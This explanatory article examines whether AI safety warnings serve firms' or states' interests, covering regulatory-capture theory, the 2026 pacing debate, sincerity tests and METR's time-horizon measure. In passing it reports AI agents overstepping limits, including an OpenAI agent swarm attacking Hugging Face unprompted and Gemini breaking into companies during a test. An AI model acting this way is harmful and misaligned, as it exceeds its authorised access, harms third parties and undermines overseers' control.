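# Whether AI safety discourse serves the power of states or firms, and how government involvement affects AI risk

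## What is the dispute about?

AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially on a large scale. Warnings about such harm reached the US Senate in 2023, and people have argued ever since about whose interests the warnings serve. Some critics say they help large AI firms shut out rivals. Others say they give states a reason to extend their control over the technology. Defenders reply that the danger is real and that only governments can contain it. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the few firms that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

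Most of the positions in this dispute appeared in a single week of September 2026. On 9 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and compulsory incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further and called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes its models more capable. One reason Amodei gave was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He wanted outside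 evaluators inside every frontier firm, common standards and speed limits among firms in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

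David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told the two firms to go ahead and slow down. In a post of 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they demanded their own regulatory framework in return, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". An editorial in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, which the Times Leader carried, also saw the "old playbook of regulatory capture". Both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public, which added to the suspicion. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that readings of Amodei's proposal ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a measure nowhere near strong enough.

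### The parties and what they fear

Safety researchers fear catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control. Some also fear its most extreme form, existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as their makers intend, put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Both statements appear in the editorial that alleged capture. Safety advocates also criticise the firms. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that a firm racing to set a good example is still racing and encourages others to race.

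Some critics worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about people. In 2024 Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* named Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian among those who accused the safety community of pushing speculative risks for ideological reasons. The article, by a self-described member of that community, argued that both camps want mandatory evaluations and share an opponent, an industry lobbying for no rules.

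Free-market critics see the law as the greater danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces a cycle from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established firms. Open-source critics add that regulation threatens open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) predicts that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups, and that Meta's open models would be the most exposed competitor. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports OpenAI's September statement that national rules should not restrict open models.

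Civil libertarians distrust the discretion that new powers give officials. Dickinson, who argues from a free-market position, shares this concern. He warns of selective enforcement and prefers the general law of fraud, contract and injury because it binds everyone, "politically favored or not". A related worry is securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that the public accepts exceptional measures.

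People who see AI as a national security issue fear that the United States will lose its lead to China. Trump rejected the call to slow down for that reason, and Sacks told CBS News that the Chinese "will race ahead" if American firms pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which in turn saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of AI governance.

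The firms disagree with one another and sometimes with their own past positions. Amodei fears a race to the bottom in which commercial pressure puts careful firms at a disadvantage, and he wants coordination so that firms can slow down without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's transparency law SB 53, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* noted in 2025. OpenAI said after the law passed that it could live with it. By September 2026, OpenAI was endorsing California bills, including some it had earlier lobbied against. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI both fear huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

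### Two models of regulatory capture

The term "regulatory capture" is central to this dispute, but people who use it often mean only half of what scholars mean. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a bad law that industry had no hand in is a different kind of policy failure, and a good law that a firm persuaded a legislature to pass is not capture either. Some industry influence is desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that firms hold.

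On this definition, the requests of September 2026 could be at most an attempt at capture, because Congress had not yet enacted a federal framework for AI. Sacks's word "bid" is therefore accurate. The first step is also hard to establish, because people who disagree about what AI regulation should achieve will disagree about whether a given law departs from that goal. When Wei and colleagues asked experts this question, they collected 14 different goals.

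The older model comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Stigler starts from the state's unique power to coerce. An industry with political influence could ask the state for money, but money attracts new firms, which take a share of it. A barrier to entry keeps them out. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well, but refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Townhall's writer cited the same board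 in an argument against Anthropic 55 years after Stigler's paper.

Admirers of Stigler's paper tend to leave out its point that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. So under his theory, whether a rule favours the biggest firm depends on who has political strength and how the rule treats firms of different sizes.

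Stigler's evidence was also thin. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set tighter weight limits on lorries where railway hauls were short, which is where lorries competed with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation: sparsely populated states have long railway hauls, and heavy lorries endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict without showing that they do, though one rule can serve both. The same objection applies to AI, where critics often treat Anthropic's support for a rule as proof, on its own, against the rule.

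Later scholars widened the concept to include rules that industry keeps weak or prevents altogether. Wei and colleagues use this wider sense. They interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024 and found that most worried about this outcome. Examples included attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, which are the amounts of training computation above which certain rules apply. Higher thresholds would exempt more models from those rules. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place when the firms were mostly resisting rules, two years before they requested binding law.

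Both models matter here because one bill can fit both. An audit requirement may cost a start-up more than it can afford, yet be easy to meet for the firm that helped draft it. Free-market critics look for the first problem and safety advocates for the second, so both can be right about the same bill. A test that looked only for strict rules would also miss a company that spent its money on blocking rules.

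### Truth, motive and effect

The dispute mixes three questions that need different evidence: whether a warning is true, why the speaker gives it, and who gains if governments act on it. Tests of AI systems and records of incidents help show whether a warning is true. The speaker's motive is easier to judge if we know what they said in private, or before they could profit from the warning, and what they have given up for the belief. Who gains from a rule depends on its wording and on which firms can afford to comply.

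The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose an established drug company tells legislators that untested medicines can kill patients and that the law should require trials. The company stands to gain from such a law. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large firms can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. But it is still true that untested medicines can kill patients. Whether the law is good depends on the harm it prevents and on the useful drugs it delays or keeps off the market, and we can't judge either from the company's profits.

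Sacks's own remarks mix the question of whether warnings about AI are true with the question of why Anthropic makes them. On a podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control over AI a legitimate worry, then said that Anthropic hyped it far beyond the evidence, then asked why and suggested an "agenda" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic*, 2026, a partisan article on his side). The first two remarks are about truth. The third is about motive, and it has force only if the second is correct, because a warning in proportion to the evidence needs no hidden agenda to explain it. When Sacks accused Anthropic that October of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Even if this journalist's impression is right,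 sincere people can be wrong about AI. They can also propose rules that happen to enrich them, since sincerity and self-interest can coexist, as Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*.

Critics of AI safety discourse can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they make some charges of capture, and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, urged people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks" while Meta had about thirty lobbyists working on AI, according to Transformer. These interests don't refute the charge of capture or the case for attending to present harms.

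When listeners cannot check a claim themselves, they should give some weight to the speaker's motive and be less persuaded by someone who stands to gain from being believed. Much of the evidence about unreleased models is held by the firms that warn about them. Sacks was right when he wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The remedy is to give access to outsiders who can examine the evidence.

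The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have benevolent intentions but argues that pacing would create a cartel anyway. Amodei had answered a similar argument in August, in posts that Arab 48's *رئيس "أنثروبيك": الضوابط التنظيمية للذكاء الاصطناعي ضرورة للحد من المخاطر* (2026) summarised in Arabic. He called it too simple to assume that regulation must concentrate power, and said that Anthropic tries to draft rules that curb some advantages of large firms and leave smaller ones more room. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the best models need enormous computing resources. If so, a proposed rule should be compared with the market that would develop without it, which may also be concentrated.

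### Chronology

- May 2023: Altman asks a US Senate subcommittee for licensing of powerful AI models; the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign.
- July 2023: Amodei asks the Senate Judiciary Committee for a testing and auditing regime.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy.
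- June 2026: Amodei calls for mandatory testing of advanced models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 9 September 2026: OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules.
- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman and Musk respond in support, and Sacks objects.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the heads of six technology firms sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reports.
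- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation.

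## How could warnings about AI danger benefit the firms that give them?

Critics describe four ways an AI firm could benefit from warning about its own product. A law passed in response to the warning may cost smaller rivals more than it costs the firm. The warning may serve as advertising, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. It may draw attention away from harm the firm's products already cause. It may also convince officials that they need the firm's experts to control the danger. These claims concern different audiences, from legislators to customers, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

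### Raising rivals' costs

Some costs of regulation are the same for a large firm and a small one. To take invented figures, suppose a law makes every AI developer buy a $20 million safety audit each year. A firm with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of that on the audit. A firm with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent, and might have to close or sell itself. If the large firm then gains customers worth more than $20 million, it makes money from the rule overall.

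Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, used this argument against Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same point using Anthropic's finances. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so it can easily afford government tests and a resident evaluator. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead with a fraction of the funds.

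Firms can benefit from warnings about AI danger without anyone lying. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because their legal competitors were shut. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who can be entirely sincere while large firms benefit. Dickinson adds that legislators might go along with a badly designed rule because a few firms gain a lot from it, while the public's loss is spread so thinly that hardly anyone organises against it.

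The strength of the argument depends on the rule. If the law exempts developers below a certain size, the firm with $100 million pays nothing, and the cost falls on challengers large enough to cross the line. If such a challenger has to spend $2 billion to train a model that the law covers, the audit adds 1 per cent to its bill, and the price of computing power keeps out far more firms than the audit does. A charge in proportion to revenue would also remove the large firm's advantage. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a different reply, that challengers were also asking governments to intervene. A later section examines whether the proposals of 2026 contain exemptions of this kind.

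A firm has more reason to want a barrier against competitors when little else protects it. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors from taking their customers. They have many users, but they spend enormous sums, and cheaper models are catching up. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need a subscription from either firm. Von Thun thinks many people in the industry are very sincere in their views on safety, but he still warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese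 AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious", though she too believes the firms have real safety worries alongside their commercial ones.

But many of the cheap open-weight models come from China. An audit law that bound only American developers would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs but not those of their Chinese competitors, putting the two firms at a disadvantage. A law that shut Chinese models out of the American market would protect them directly. Their weak protection from competition is therefore a better reason to be suspicious of restrictions on foreign open models than of domestic audits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models in July, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. That warning has some basis, however. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology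 at the University of Staffordshire, points out that third parties strip open models of their tendency to refuse harmful requests and then distribute the altered versions.

### Danger as advertising

Most industries play down the dangers of what they sell. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe.

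AI may be an exception because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one that customers pay for. A reactor doesn't produce more electricity because it could melt down, but a model that can break into computer systems can probably also help their owners find and repair the flaws. A firm that says a model is too dangerous to release is therefore also saying that the model is very capable. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay, which uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times, doubled as a "positioning statement".

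The blogger at Tech Trenches offers a chronology as evidence. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2, built by a research team that Amodei led, was too dangerous to release in full. In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Mythos as too dangerous for the public. On 4 June, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale, its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI that builds itself. Amodei's September essay came out ten days before a new model, and his November essay came out eleven days after the shares began trading. The blogger admits he can't prove anyone planned this, but says he doesn't need to.

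He needs more than coincidences of timing, because Anthropic now has so many launches and financial events that such coincidences are hard to avoid. For the autumn he names two model launches (22 September and 9 November), the public filing for the share sale (26 October) and the listing (19 November). Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fall within 11 days of one of these events. If Amodei had picked his dates at random, he would probably still have landed near one.

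The share price doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. On the same day, the index provider MSCI added the stock to its global indexes, which forces funds that track them to buy it. Tech Trenches mentions this and doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from the essay.

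Warning that a model is capable may attract buyers, but warning that nobody can fully control it describes a defect. A company looking for software to handle its accounts won't be reassured to learn that a similar program attacked another firm without instructions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed the attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. If Google had thought such stories helped sales, it would presumably have disclosed the attacks sooner. The advertising argument is therefore plausible for claims about what a model can do, but much less so for the loss-of-control incidents that made up half of Amodei's case in September.

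A reputation for caution can also be worth money to a firm because it helps with recruiting, and skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the firm was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and counts it as a public benefit, since rivals copy the practice. Zvi likes the dynamic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite its safety practices whether or not those practices drew them there.

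### Drawing attention from present harms

Kayser-Bril mainly argues that AI executives talk about a possible future catastrophe to make the damage their systems do today look small. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with an older way of deflecting criticism. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. An opinion piece in Undark argues that AI companies have a motive to focus on a hypothetical threat because doing so requires far less sacrifice than repairing immediate harm.

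Kayser-Bril supports the claim with a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. At the time the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the industry's language about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI firms had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

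This order of events fits his theory, but it also fits others. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and officials may have changed their minds because the technology had changed. The executives also did not act as a single group. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei considers the 2023 moratorium letter premature. And the AI Act, as von Thun notes, now requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties fall on the same large firms that issued the warnings, so if executives hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it largely failed to do so in Europe.

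The attention argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument about rivals' costs, because a firm that wants to burden its rivals needs a strict, binding law, while one that wants to distract legislators would prefer speeches and voluntary codes. A company could pursue these aims at different times, but a critic who accuses it of pursuing both at once has to explain how they fit together. Evidence of what the firms lobbied for, which a later section covers, would help show which aim they had.

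Many critics have worried that these warnings distract the public as well as politicians. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how society weighs large risks, quotes and disputes that editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

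Hoes and Gilardi ran all three experiments in the first half of 2024, recruiting participants through a commercial survey platform. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

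Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this measure mixed up a harm's likelihood with its impact, so participants in the second study rated likelihood and impact separately, and those in the third used all three measures. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

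| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
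| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many comparisons the researchers made. By the usual standard of 0.05, the headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, at least on the five-point scale. In the first study, they also made people somewhat more worried about immediate harms. Only one result suggests that they distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance. This result did not recur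 in the larger third study.

Whatever they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

The paper's title is firmer than its results, which the text describes as mixed on immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The researchers don't appear to have been hoping for this answer, since Hoes announced the paper with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding. The experiments measured opinions only after a single reading of five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.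 The samples were balanced by ideology and gender but did not represent the whole population.

Public attitudes also don't determine how legislators spend their time. Survey participants can give every risk a high rating, but a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. If it has ten and spends six on loss of control, it has four left for discrimination and deepfakes, even if voters care about those as much as before. Legislators also take their agenda from party leaders, officials and lobbyists, whose priorities may differ from the public's. Of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named any other. Kayser-Bril's evidence for his claim is a handful of official documents and one speech. A proper test would count the hearings, bills and staff hours devoted to each kind of harm before and after the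 spring of 2023.

By 2026, some harms once discussed as future risks were also happening. KTVU lists real incidents with victims, including break-ins by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A firm that talks about loss of control now draws attention to its own record, so the subject is a poor distraction from present harms.

### A claim to be trusted as the expert

Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings also let executives argue that only the makers of AI can harness it. An official who accepts this will ask the firms what to measure, which tests to require and whom to hire. The firms then influence the rules before anyone drafts them, without having to ask for anything. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, nine experts cited firms' management of information as a source of influence, and seven cited what the researchers call cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people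 whose standing impresses them.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) extends the worry from people to tools. It argues that technologies which firms present as improving safety, privacy or fairness can help those firms avoid the burden of existing rules or secure more favourable ones in future. The paper takes this distinction from a framework that Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain file-sharing networks, whose developers designed their software so that copyright law was hard to apply. Suppose a firm invents a safety test and a legislature writes it into law. The test may be excellent, but the firm has then decided what counts as safe, and its own models will probably do well on it.

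Amodei concedes part of this. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in September, in a passage that Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. These proposals would work against the interests of a firm that wanted to remain the only expert, provided that the outsiders really get the access.

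Zvi writes that AI firms have so far admitted outside evaluators but have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public has METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. This is better than having only Anthropic's word, but Anthropic still decides what other people can check.

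This mechanism needs the least planning of the four. The firms know more than anyone else about their models, so officials would depend on them even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. That dependence is a reason for governments to employ their own experts. It gives no reason to think the danger is small, and von Thun, who raises the conflict of interest, says he isn't telling people not to worry about safety.

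### Testing sincerity by costly action

A firm can easily give a warning it does not believe, so people who doubt the firms' sincerity often look at what they do. An action is good evidence of belief when a firm that did not believe the warning would have been unlikely to act that way. This means the action has to put the firm at some disadvantage, and there should be no ordinary commercial reason for it.

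The most discussed example came from Anthropic on 30 November 2026. The firm had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei gave two main reasons. The firm wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

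Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable, a rule Lotz describes as experimental (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was transferring over 100 more (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

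Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American firms are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of Anthropic's lead over China. It is also about a third of the four-month gap that Mozilla estimates between Anthropic and open-weight models. Anthropic's weak advantages over competitors give it a motive to seek protection, but they also make a voluntary delay more damaging. Google did not wait, and Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

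OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The firm said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It gave up the income from a model it had already built, which outsiders can see more easily than a change to a training schedule. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. A model that acts without permission might also bring lawsuits, so a firm that didn't care about preventing catastrophe could have made the same choice.

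Other actions point the other way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the firm would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge matters most when keeping it would hurt the firm, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition grew. It also kept releasing new models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the shares were listed.

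Sceptics add that a pause can serve the firm that makes it. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it start. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough to resume. It had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, and five weeks later it presented the delay as an act of leadership. The blogger concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so he believes Anthropic did postpone something. The pause is also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) highlights Amodei's note that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

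The stated purpose of the delay also weakens it as a test. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a firm that cared only about profit would want to keep competitors from stealing them. Better alignment also makes for a better product. Anthropic's longer hold on Mythos, from February to June 2026, is stronger evidence. Amodei later wrote that it had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, but Anthropic waited four months with a finished model, which is hard to explain as ordinary scheduling.

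Whether an action looks sincere also depends on the belief it is judged against. Amodei has never said that AI development should stop. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and a delay of some weeks is consistent with that view. The delay looks small to people who expect worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The record of 2026 supports him. Both firms have accepted delays that probably cost them money, so it is hard to maintain that they believe none of what they say, but neither has yet accepted a loss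 that would take it out of the race.

### Who gains from the charge of capture

People who accuse AI firms of seeking capture can have a lot of money at stake themselves, as the invented audit shows. If the law fails, a start-up with revenue of $100 million saves $20 million a year, or 20 per cent of its revenue. An investor with stakes in ten such start-ups benefits from a combined saving of $200 million a year. Relative to their size, the start-ups and their investor have a far stronger reason to oppose the audit than the large firm has to support it. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm whose charges of capture Wei and colleagues doubted, is an investor of this kind.

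Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to object. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that held them responsible for altered versions could be harder on them than on a firm that keeps its model on its own servers. Meta, which was publishing open models when Clegg dismissed "speculative future risks", stood to gain if legislators agreed with him. Le Pogam's interest is less direct. His company makes video tools, so a law that covered only frontier developers might never apply to it, but it might well benefit from faster progress in other companies' models.

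Campaigners against AI's present harms compete for attention, though they don't stand to profit as the firms do. For example, AlgorithmWatch's work reporting on automated decision-making gets less notice when politicians talk about extinction instead.

One way to judge these critics is by what they would accept in place of the rules they oppose. Von Thun wants the evaluation and reporting duties of the European AI Act, along with competition law and requirements that AI services work with one another so that customers can switch. His proposals would bind the large firms and make it harder for them to exclude rivals. A critic who calls every safety rule regulatory capture and offers no other way to deal with the danger is asking for the outcome his investors or company would have wanted anyway.

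## How far has AI development got, and who measured it?

The case for slowing AI down rests on the factual claims that AI systems have become far more capable and that they now speed up work on their successors. Many of the figures behind these claims come from AI firms or from outsiders working on the firms' terms, so it matters who produced each figure and how.

### The time horizon

People who argue about AI progress most often cite the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, the non-profit that worked inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. One of the longer tasks, according to the blog emptysqua.re,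 is speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people because ordinary benchmarks, or standard tests, become saturated. This means that models score so well that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. By 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. To put six years of models on one scale, METR pooled three sets of tasks. One contains 66 short pieces of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

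METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, and METR takes that value of t as the horizon.

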